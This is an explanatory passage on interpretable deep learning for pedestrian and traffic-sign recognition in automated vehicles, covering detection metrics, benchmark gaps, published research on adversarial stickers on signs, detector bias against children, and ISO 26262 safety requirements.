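# Interpretable deep learning for pedestrian and traffic-sign recognition in automated driving

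## What do these networks do, and what counts as an explanation?

In automated driving, a computer system does some or all of a human driver's work. It must keep track of what is on and around the road, using cameras, often together with lidar (laser ranging) and radar. Cameras supply much of the information needed to interpret the scene. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, says that lidar provides 3D geometry, radar tracks speed through rain and fog, and cameras detect street signs and traffic-light colours.

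A *perception network* is a deep neural network that turns camera images into statements such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". It is a long chain of arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network's outputs match the labels. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network classified a mailbox as a child, which makes it harder to argue that the vehicle is safe. Interpretable deep learning is the research field that tries to explain why these networks produce the outputs they do.

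### From pixels to a detection

*CityPersons* (2017) is a collection of 5,000 street images from 27 cities in and around Germany, with a box around each pedestrian. Each image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's input for one image is a little over six million numbers.

Feifel, Bonarens and Köster built a detector for such frames in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*. Its first layers combine neighbouring pixels into features. In networks of this type, the early features tend to be edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into larger patterns. By the end of this stage, the image has become a grid of 512 by 256 cells, called the latent space. Each cell holds 256 numbers that summarise the part of the picture around it but have no names that people would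 recognise.

Two short calculations then run on every cell. One produces a score between 0 and 1 for whether the centre of a pedestrian lies there. The other estimates the pedestrian's height in pixels, and the width is set to 0.41 times the height, a typical proportion for people in street images. The score is the detector's confidence. The software discards cells that score below a threshold (0.1 in this detector) and turns the rest into boxes. Neighbouring cells often score highly for the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and removes the others. The output is a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be right. However, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster count unreliable confidence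 among the known weaknesses of deep networks, so it is safer to treat confidence as a score than as a probability.

This network does *detection*, which means it reports where the people are. *Classification* is the simpler task of giving one label to a whole image. A traffic-sign classifier typically starts from a crop that already contains a sign and produces a score for every class in its list, perhaps 0.97 for "stop" and 0.02 for "no entry". Detection repeats classification many times, and the detector above chooses between pedestrian and background in each of its 131,072 cells. Older detectors slid a window across the picture, classified the contents at each position, and repeated the sweep at many sizes.

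Because detection repeats the classification across many regions, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. At 131,072 regions per frame, a classifier that wrongly accepts one background region in ten thousand would yield about 13 false alarms in every image before clean-up. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues found that performance on cropped windows correlated only weakly with performance on full images, and that the ranking of competing methods changed substantially between the two tests. For signs, a high score on neat crops shows only how well a network reads a sign, but the vehicle must find the sign first.

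### The driving stack

Engineers usually divide the software of an automated vehicle into a sequence of components called the driving stack. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) uses three: perception, then planning and prediction, then control. For example, perception detects a pedestrian at the kerb. Prediction estimates where that person will be in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. In such a stack, the planner can brake for a pedestrian only if perception has detected them.

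The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a single network covers most or all of the sequence. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge such systems much less interpretable, because engineers can trace an error more easily when the components are separate. Industry has still moved some way toward end-to-end systems. Waymo says it had separate modules early on for pedestrian detection, tracking cars and traffic lights, and now prefers fewer, larger models. A Waymo vice president says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that its competitors rely more and more on single end-to-end systems, though this is a company's description of its rivals.

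Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical representations and train together, but also output explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo keeps these explicit outputs partly to run safety checks while the vehicle drives, and a separate onboard layer verifies each proposed path. When a system has a "pedestrian" output, engineers can also look for the reasons behind that output, whereas in a system that goes straight from pixels to steering they can only look for the reasons behind the steering.

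### Measuring a detector

To score a detector, a benchmark compares its boxes with the boxes that human annotators drew. The comparison rests on *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Pedestrian benchmarks commonly require an IoU above 0.5 for a match. Suppose the true box is 41 pixels wide and 100 tall. A detected box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.61 and counts as a match. At 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.34, and the benchmark records both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

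Matched boxes are true positives (TP), detections without a match are false positives (FP), and pedestrians without a match are false negatives (FN). Most of the common measures are calculated from these counts. The last column below assumes a test of 50 images with 100 pedestrians in total, in which the detector finds 90 pedestrians and produces 30 false positives.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
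|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.10 |
| False positives per image | FP / number of images | 0.6 |

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, and researchers use it for both classifiers and detectors. For pedestrian detection, they more often plot miss rate against false positives per image. Dollár and colleagues prefer this plot for vehicles because there is a limit on acceptable false positives per image, no matter how crowded the street is.

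All of these numbers depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold lets more boxes through, so the detector tends to miss fewer people and raise more false alarms. The *log-average miss rate* condenses the whole trade-off into one figure. It takes the miss rate $m_i$ at nine levels of false positives per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and forms their geometric mean:

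$$\mathrm{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right)$$

A lower score is better. A geometric mean leans towards small values (for 2% and 50% it is 10%, where the ordinary average is 26%), so good results at the lenient end of the range can partly offset bad ones at the strict end. A vehicle also drives with only one threshold at a time, whereas the score averages results from nine.

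Most published scores also exclude the pedestrians who are hardest to detect. A benchmark's "reasonable" subset counts only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body out of view. The others become "ignore" regions, where neither detections nor misses affect the score. Dollár and colleagues introduced this subset because results beyond it were so poor. Their best detector had a log-average miss rate of 51% on the reasonable subset and 83% on all annotated pedestrians. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. TU Delft's benchmark page for the EuroCity Persons dataset lists a leading entry with miss rates of 4.2% on the reasonable subset, 21.6% on occluded pedestrians and 13.9% on all pedestrians.

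With the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person who appears 50 pixels tall is only about 36 metres away, a distance that a car at 55 km/h covers in about 2.4 seconds. A higher-resolution camera would capture the same person at 50 pixels from farther away.

The reasonable subset can also leave out people who are right in front of the car. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, attribute this to the selection rule, which considers only a box's height and how much of it is visible. They re-sorted the CityPersons validation images by braking distance, which they estimated at 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h. Of the clearly visible pedestrians, 348 stood within that distance and 1,269 beyond it, so the usual score mostly reflects how well a network detects people in the background. The re-sorting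 also changed the comparison between networks. On the reasonable subset, one design scored 9.1% and another 11.6%, where lower is better, averaged over 11 training runs each. For pedestrians within braking distance, counting only false alarms unrelated to any real person, the scores were 1.6% and 1.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. A better benchmark score may therefore say little about how well a network detects the pedestrians the car is most at risk of hitting.

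### Kinds of explanation

None of these measures shows why an error occurred. An *explanation* is a human-readable account of why a network gave an output, or of what it has learned. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 6254.

A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate calculation after training that leaves the network unchanged. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) reserves post-hoc methods for models that are too opaque or too complex for people to inspect directly. An *inherently interpretable* network is designed so that people can understand part of its computation. In the detector of Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, for example, people can follow the steps from the latent space to the final box, but the earlier feature extraction is as opaque as in any other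 network.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as a missed cyclist in one frame. A *global* explanation concerns the whole network, for instance which properties it generally uses to tell a speed-limit sign from a stop sign. Kuznietsov and colleagues add a middle level for groups of inputs, which would suit a question about all the pedestrians a detector missed at night.

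The most important distinction for safety is between faithful and plausible explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software whose terms apply equally to vision, defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An engineer will investigate an explanation that seems odd, but probably not one that seems sensible. Plausibility is also easier to check, since it takes only a person's opinion. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)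 notes that the results can vary across tasks and models, and still describes testing faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### One stop sign, four explanations

Suppose a camera image shows an American stop sign, a red octagon with the word STOP in white, and the network correctly labels it "stop".

A *heat map* shows the influential regions of an image in bright colours. These regions might cover the whole sign, but they often cover only part of it, such as the middle two letters. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports heat maps for a "wrong-way driver" pictogram in which the car at the top had no influence, apparently because the two cars at the bottom were enough to separate the sign from the 23 other classes in the experiment. A heat map shows only where the influential regions are. A bright patch over the letters is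 equally consistent with a network that relies on their shape and one that relies on the contrast of white against red.

An explanation by *concept* describes an image using properties that have human names, such as "red, octagonal, carries the word STOP". Explicit rules can use these properties. The system in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) converts each image into logical facts about colour, shape and text, and learns from examples a rule that defines a stop sign. People can read and dispute the rule, but they still have to trust the step that extracts properties such as "red" from the pixels.

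A *prototype* is a learned reference point inside the network that the network compares with new inputs. The explanation would be that a region of the input resembles a stored example of a stop sign, and an engineer can monitor the numerical distance between the two. A person still has to work out what they have in common, which could be the shape of the sign or the grey sky behind it.

Finally, a model that handles text could produce a *sentence*, such as "This is a red octagonal stop sign, so the vehicle must stop." *SignReasoner* (2026) includes a real example, a caption for a blue direction sign. It gives the colour, the pattern and the names of three roads, and adds that the design is meant to be simple and clear. The caption describes the sign but does not show which of those properties the model used to recognise it.

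### What safety engineers do

Safety engineers work backwards from harm. They identify hazards, such as the vehicle driving through a junction without stopping, and set requirements that would prevent them. They then gather evidence from data, tests and analysis that the system meets those requirements, and assemble all of this into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Standards for road vehicles guide the work, which *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) divides into seven stages. The last two take place after release and consist of monitoring on the road and investigating incidents. For a perception network, much of the effort goes into tracing causes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that misses a stop sign because someone has placed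 an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead it, in the scene. The patch is the *triggering condition*. It exposes the network's brittleness, which is a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a weakness in the intended function rather than a broken part. A network can also miss a stop sign because its training data contained no sign of that design. A test score would record the same error in both cases, but the remedies differ, so the engineer has to find out which of the two happened.

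## Why are pedestrians and traffic signs hard to recognise safely?

To trace the cause of an error, an engineer needs some idea of what a correct reason would have been. For traffic signs, engineers can look this up, because each country has a limited set of signs and specifies the shape, colours and symbol of each one in writing. If an explanation shows which features led a network to label a sign "stop", people can agree that the octagon, the red and the letters are the right grounds, and that something is wrong if the network relied on the hedge behind the sign.

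Nobody has defined "pedestrian" well enough for a rule-based program to recognise every one, and Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that nobody could. A pedestrian may be running, sitting in a wheelchair or bending over a pram. They may be wearing a raincoat or a carnival costume, or have only their head showing above a parked car. Engineers use neural networks because a network can learn from examples what they cannot specify. However, as Willers and colleagues point out, the network learns correlations between pixels and labels, and without a specification it is hard to say which of those correlations are acceptable.

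### Near-perfect scores on signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public test for sign classifiers. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It has 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes, taken from more than 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each as the car drove towards it. All images of one physical sign are in either the training data or the test data, so a network cannot score well by remembering particular signposts.

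Computers reached human level on the GTSRB test early. Thirty-two people divided the 12,630 test images among themselves and labelled 98.84% correctly. The best of eight people in a preliminary round then labelled the whole test set and scored 99.22%. The winning program, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%, and even a simple linear classifier scored 95.68%. The top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, scored 99.71%, or about 37 errors in the whole test set. The comparison is a little unfair to people because they rarely have to identify a sign from a small, dark image that leaves out the surrounding street.

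The committee of networks and the best person also made different kinds of errors, which the total scores don't show. On speed limits, the committee scored 99.47% and the person 98.32%. On signs with a distinctive shape, the person made no mistakes and the committee scored 99.22%. A single physical sign, a yellow diamond that marks a priority road, caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The camera had overexposed about half the images of that sign, erasing most of the yellow centre, but people still recognised the diamond.

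Another entry shows that a score reveals little about how a network recognises signs. One team converted all its images to greyscale before training, and its network still scored 98.31%, close to the human average. Colour is part of the definition of almost every sign, but this network could not have used it, and an engineer could not have learned that from the score alone.

### What the benchmark leaves out

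The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) covers only one country, in daylight, through one camera. Sign designs can differ greatly between countries. A German speed limit sign shows the number inside a red ring, while an American one shows it on a white rectangle below the words "SPEED LIMIT". A high score on German signs therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise American ones. The benchmark also leaves out rare signs, because Stallkamp and colleagues collected 70 classes but dropped those with too few examples, leaving 43.

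Some signs within one country are nearly identical, such as speed-limit signs that differ by a single digit. Most programs in the competition made many of their errors among speed-limit signs or triangular warning signs. They typically confused an exclamation mark with a traffic light, or a winding road with a leaping deer, both of which appear as a diagonal black band in the middle of the triangle. The smallest images are only 15 pixels across, too small to show such details well. The benchmark counts all errors equally, so reading 30 as 80 is penalised no more than mistaking a deer for a winding road.

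Damage and dirt also make signs harder to recognise. Graffiti and reflections caused a few of the winning committee's errors, on images that people read easily. The test set contains too few such cases to measure how well a network recognises faded or bent signs.

A network can also label images correctly by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with it. If most of the stop signs in a dataset stood in front of hedges, a network could learn to look for hedges. GTSRB keeps images of the same physical sign out of both the training and test sets at once, which prevents a network from exploiting individual signposts. This does not help against a shortcut present throughout the data, because the shortcut also works on the test images. The linear classifier in the competition had a mild version of this problem. It often labelled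 other round signs as speed limits, which Stallkamp and colleagues attribute to speed limits making up a third of the dataset. Researchers have since deliberately added shortcuts to a variant of GTSRB to test whether explanations reveal them.

### Altered signs

People can also alter a sign so that a network misreads it but human drivers do not. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with black and white stickers that looked like ordinary graffiti. They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from various distances and angles. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen, a 45 mph speed limit, in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

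The experiment favoured the attackers. They had full access to the networks, which they had built themselves and which were not especially accurate. One scored 91% on its test set and the other 95.7%, about the same as GTSRB's linear classifier. They also attacked only the labelling of a sign and left out the step of finding it in the street. The result is still evidence about what the classifier relied on. The altered sign was a red octagon with a word people could read. A network that relied on those properties in the way people do would have kept its answer, so the classifier must have relied at least partly on something else.

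Such attacks have also been tested on commercial cars. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign-recognition system under real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test with four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a network, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and drove each car past altered stop signs, speed-limit signs or both. They tested 30 combinations of method, network used to design the attack, sign and car, and drove each one three times.

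The altered sign had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two hid stop signs from the same car on all three drives, but that car still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one network to another. The cars drove at 5 mph in afternoon sunshine, so the results may not carry over to other speeds and weather.

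Wang and colleagues think that part of the difference comes from how cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign. One correct reading is enough for such a car to store a sign, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to make the network miss it at every moment when it might be detected. One wrong reading is also enough, which makes false signs more dangerous. If an attack works in half of the frames, its frame-by-frame score would be 50% whether it hides a real sign or creates a fake one, but the car would probably still register the real sign, and would also register the fake one.

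Manufacturers do not publish their sign-reading software, so Wang and colleagues could test it only from outside. They found that one car had a weakness with stop signs but could only guess why. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the detection of different signs separately.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, is one of the main causes of missed pedestrians. Feifel and colleagues list published results for ten detectors on the CityPersons benchmark, the most recent from 2022. Log-average miss rates range from 8.7% to 11.0% on the benchmark's "reasonable" subset. For pedestrians with less than 65% of the body visible, the detectors with a published score have miss rates of 32.6% to 53.3%. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, misses 3% of fully visible pedestrians and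 27% of largely hidden ones.

Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, using labels that record which joints are visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for an eye, an ear or the nose. The miss rate was also about 7 points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. Detectors missed people seen from the side, as those crossing in front of a car usually are, more often than people seen from the front or back.

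These are correlations, and a parked car that hides a person's ankle usually hides the knees as well, so the 21 points are not the effect of the ankle alone. An experiment that changes one thing at a time gives clearer evidence. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, pasted a picture of a cardboard box over the upper body of every pedestrian in their test images, as if each person were carrying a parcel. A small detector then lost its pedestrian prediction completely in 8.3% of the frames. A second network, trained with labels for only the lower half of the body, coped better, but its accuracy still fell from 0.845 to 0.787, where 1 is perfect. The box covered nothing that this network had to find, so the network had apparently learned to use the upper body as a clue to the legs.

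Pedestrians who appear small are also harder to detect. In tests by Feifel and colleagues, four detector designs had average miss-rate scores of 3.8% to 5.2% for clearly visible people within braking distance and 9.0% to 12.4% for those farther away. Lowering the confidence threshold can reduce misses but doesn't always eliminate them, and it produces more false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 networks and set each one to the threshold at which it missed the fewest people within braking distance. The lowest false-alarm rate among the networks at these settings was 0.48 per image, counting only false alarms unrelated to any real person. Seven networks still missed someone within braking distance at a threshold of 0.01.

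### Children, skin tone and darkness

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, asked whether detectors miss some groups more than others. They labelled pedestrians in four sets of street images by age and gender, took skin-tone labels from an existing dataset, and ran eight detectors. They used only the "reasonable" subset, which excludes heavily occluded pedestrians, so hidden bodies explain few of the misses. The table gives the average miss rates from the final version of the study, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

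| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The clearest result is that all eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. The night-time figure for children is less certain because the main set of night images contains only 68 children.

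Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up less space in the image. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. This fits their explanation, but so would a network trained on too few images of children. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate the two causes. A sharper camera might solve the problem if it comes from size, but would do little if it comes from the training data.

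The evidence on skin tone conflicts. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin in BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues also found worse performance on people with darker skin, with a gap of 7.5 points. In the final version, the average gap is 0.4 points in the opposite direction and is not significant, although three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points. On these figures, the difference between age groups is well supported and the difference by skin tone is not, but the skin-tone result should be tested again because it changed so much between versions of one study.

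Darkness roughly doubled the miss rate for adults. At night, six of the eight detectors also missed women significantly more often than men, a difference that was almost absent by day.

### New cities and new datasets

A change from day to night, to another city or to another camera is a *domain shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained or tested and those in which it has to work. Five of the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested were trained on CityPersons, which contains mostly German street scenes, and then run on images from 12 European countries. Three of these designs have similar published scores on CityPersons itself (lower is better): 8.7% for F2DNet, 9.2% for Cascade R-CNN and 11.0% for CSP. On the new images, at a confidence threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN did best of the three, missing just under 6% of pedestrians, while F2DNet missed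 11% and CSP 25%.

These numbers show that detectors with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of four elsewhere. The training data may be part of the reason, since this version of Cascade R-CNN was first trained on several large and varied datasets. The numbers do not measure how much accuracy the detectors lost because of the move itself, because the two sets of scores use different measures and the European test includes many half-hidden people whom the "reasonable" subset leaves out.

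The results of Li and colleagues show a similar pattern. Four of their detectors were general ones that recognise many kinds of object, and four were specialists for pedestrians. The specialists did worse, missing between 34% and 45% of adults, compared with between 5% and 14% for the general detectors. Among the people with skin-tone labels, all from BDD100K, the specialists missed at least 43% of those with lighter skin, and the general detectors at most 8%. This is probably because the specialists had adapted too closely to the benchmarks they were designed for, though differences in how the detectors assign confidence could also contribute.

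Conditions also change after a vehicle goes on sale. Willers and colleagues note that even if a network were perfectly trained, the world would slowly become less like its training data, for instance as new vehicles with unfamiliar shapes appear.

### Reflective clothing

Some failures depend on a detail that seems irrelevant or even helpful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars, each driving at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The table shows how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy,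 with low beams and the street lighting that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strips help human drivers, who recognise the moving pattern as a person. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down for a dummy wearing them in any trial, under any lighting. The Honda had earlier earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the institute's own night-time rating, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. More light did not always help either. With the dummy in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% under dim street lighting but by 62% when the lighting was twice as bright.

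IIHS tested whole cars, including their sensors, software and brakes, and does not know why two of them failed. The strips may have overexposed the camera image, much as the sun washed out the yellow diamond in GTSRB, or the training data may have contained too few people wearing such strips. The Subaru stopped fully in all but one of its trials, so the problem is solvable.

Emergency braking has improved overall. *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article on tests by the American motoring organisation of that name, reports that cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. In the same tests, high-visibility clothing sometimes helped and sometimes made the cars fail to detect the pedestrian at all, so a road worker wearing it may go undetected despite the better average.

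### Ten misses in a row

A vehicle does not depend on a single image. Its camera takes many each second, and a pedestrian whom the network misses in one frame may turn up in the next. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame, and that the vehicle can still brake in time unless it misses the same person ten times in a row. At 25 frames per second, ten frames take 0.4 seconds. If every miss is an independent accident, like the roll of a die, the chance of ten in a row is

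$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

or one in ten billion. On that assumption, a mediocre detector becomes an extremely reliable one simply by looking again.

Suppose one pedestrian in ten wears a certain coat, and the detector never recognises anyone wearing it but always recognises everyone else. The detector then misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame. Because it misses the same people every time, the chance that it misses a randomly chosen pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is also 10%.

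Most real detectors will lie between these extremes. Let $c$ be the share of pedestrians whom the detector always misses, and $q$ the chance of an independent miss in each frame for everyone else. Then

$$P(\text{ten misses}) = c + (1-c)\,q^{10}$$

The three detectors below have the same miss rate per frame.

| Always missed ($c$) | Miss rate for everyone else ($q$) | Overall miss rate per frame | Chance of ten misses in a row |
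|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, only one pedestrian in a hundred wears the coat, yet ten consecutive misses are a hundred million times more likely than in the top row. Almost all of the danger comes from this small group, whom the detector always misses.

The tests in this section suggest that such groups exist. Two cars failed to brake in every trial with reflective strips. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each altered sign worked against a given car on either all three drives or none. Repetition does not protect against such failures, and neither does a car's memory for signs, because it needs at least one correct reading. A second sensor helps only if the same circumstance does not make it fail too.

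A miss rate calculated over single frames does not show whether a detector's misses are scattered or fall repeatedly on the same person. Willers and colleagues warn that consecutive frames are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests, so adding more frames of the same people does not help much. Engineers can look for runs of misses on the same person, which would show that the errors share a cause. To predict who else is at risk, they also have to know whether that cause is the person's coat, their posture or the light behind them.

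## What do safety requirements ask of a perception network?

Three ISO documents guide how engineers deal with hazards such as a vehicle failing to brake for a person crossing the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for artificial intelligence. Engineers who follow these documents derive requirements for the perception network and then have to show that the network meets them, although they cannot understand how it works by reading its weights.

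### From a hazard to a requirement

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process the standard prescribes. Engineers first list the hazards and rate the risk of each, a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each hazard they set a safety goal, such as "the vehicle brakes in time for any person crossing its path". They refine the goal into requirements on functions, then on technical systems, and finally on hardware and software.

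The risk rating combines three judgements. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people would be hurt. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause harm. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for a driver or anyone else to prevent the harm. Together they determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. For hazards rated at least 1 on each scale, adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

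In a city, a driverless car that fails to brake for someone crossing would probably rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If an attentive driver could often brake in time, controllability might be rated C2, which would give ASIL C. On a motorway, where people rarely cross, exposure might be only E2, which would give ASIL B even without a driver. The same weakness in a network can therefore require different amounts of work depending on where the vehicle drives and whether a driver is supervising it.

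An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software, on the principle that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It does not set a permitted miss rate. Each safety requirement takes the ASIL of the hazard it addresses, so a pedestrian detector may have to meet the demands of ASIL D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) notes that, for error handling, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, such as slowing down when a component fails, from ASIL C upwards, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D.

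### How far away must the network detect a person?

To turn the safety goal into a requirement on the detector, engineers need to know how much road the car uses to stop. A car at speed $v$ covers the distance $vt$ during a reaction time $t$, and then $v^2/2a$ while braking at a constant deceleration $a$:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) it travels 6.9 metres before the brakes take effect and 13.8 metres afterwards, or about 21 metres in total.

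At that distance $d$, a person of height $H$ appears $h = fH/d$ pixels tall in the image from a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels. The table uses a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult of 1.7 metres and a child of 1.1 metres.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Adult in the image | Child in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 373 pixels | 241 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 164 pixels | 106 pixels |
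| 80 km/h | 46 m | 73 pixels | 47 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 49 pixels | 32 pixels |

At 50 km/h, the adult is more than three times the 50-pixel height that benchmarks usually require. The adult is just below this cut-off at 100 km/h, and the child is already below it at 80 km/h. The "reasonable" subset excludes people this small, so a good score on it doesn't show that a fast car will detect them in time. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 100 km/h grows to 110 metres and the adult's height in the image falls to 31 pixels. For 30 km/h, Feifel and colleagues assumed a far more cautious 22 metres, compared with 9 metres in the table, which allows for a slower reaction or gentler braking.

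The network also has to detect pedestrians outside the lane. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about two. A pedestrian the car would otherwise hit may therefore still be two metres to the side of its path, perhaps on the pavement, when the car has to start reacting.

Frames in which the network misses a pedestrian use up reaction time. If ten misses in a row delay braking by 0.4 seconds at 50 km/h, a car that would have stopped just short of the pedestrian hits them at about 32 km/h.

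From these figures, an engineer might write this requirement: "At speeds up to 50 km/h, the detector reports every person at least 1.1 metres tall who is within 21 metres and no more than two metres from the vehicle's path, after at most five frames." Engineers can test most of this requirement directly, but the word "person" is a problem because nobody can fully define it.

### Why reviewing a network is not like reviewing code

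Under ISO 26262, engineers check software against its requirements by comparing each stage of the design, including the code, with the stage before it (verification) and by running the software and examining the results (testing). They also trace each requirement from a safety goal down to the lines of code that fulfil it. In a hand-written braking function, for example, one line might compare the distance to a pedestrian with the stopping distance. A reviewer can see which requirement that line serves and whether the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "less than".

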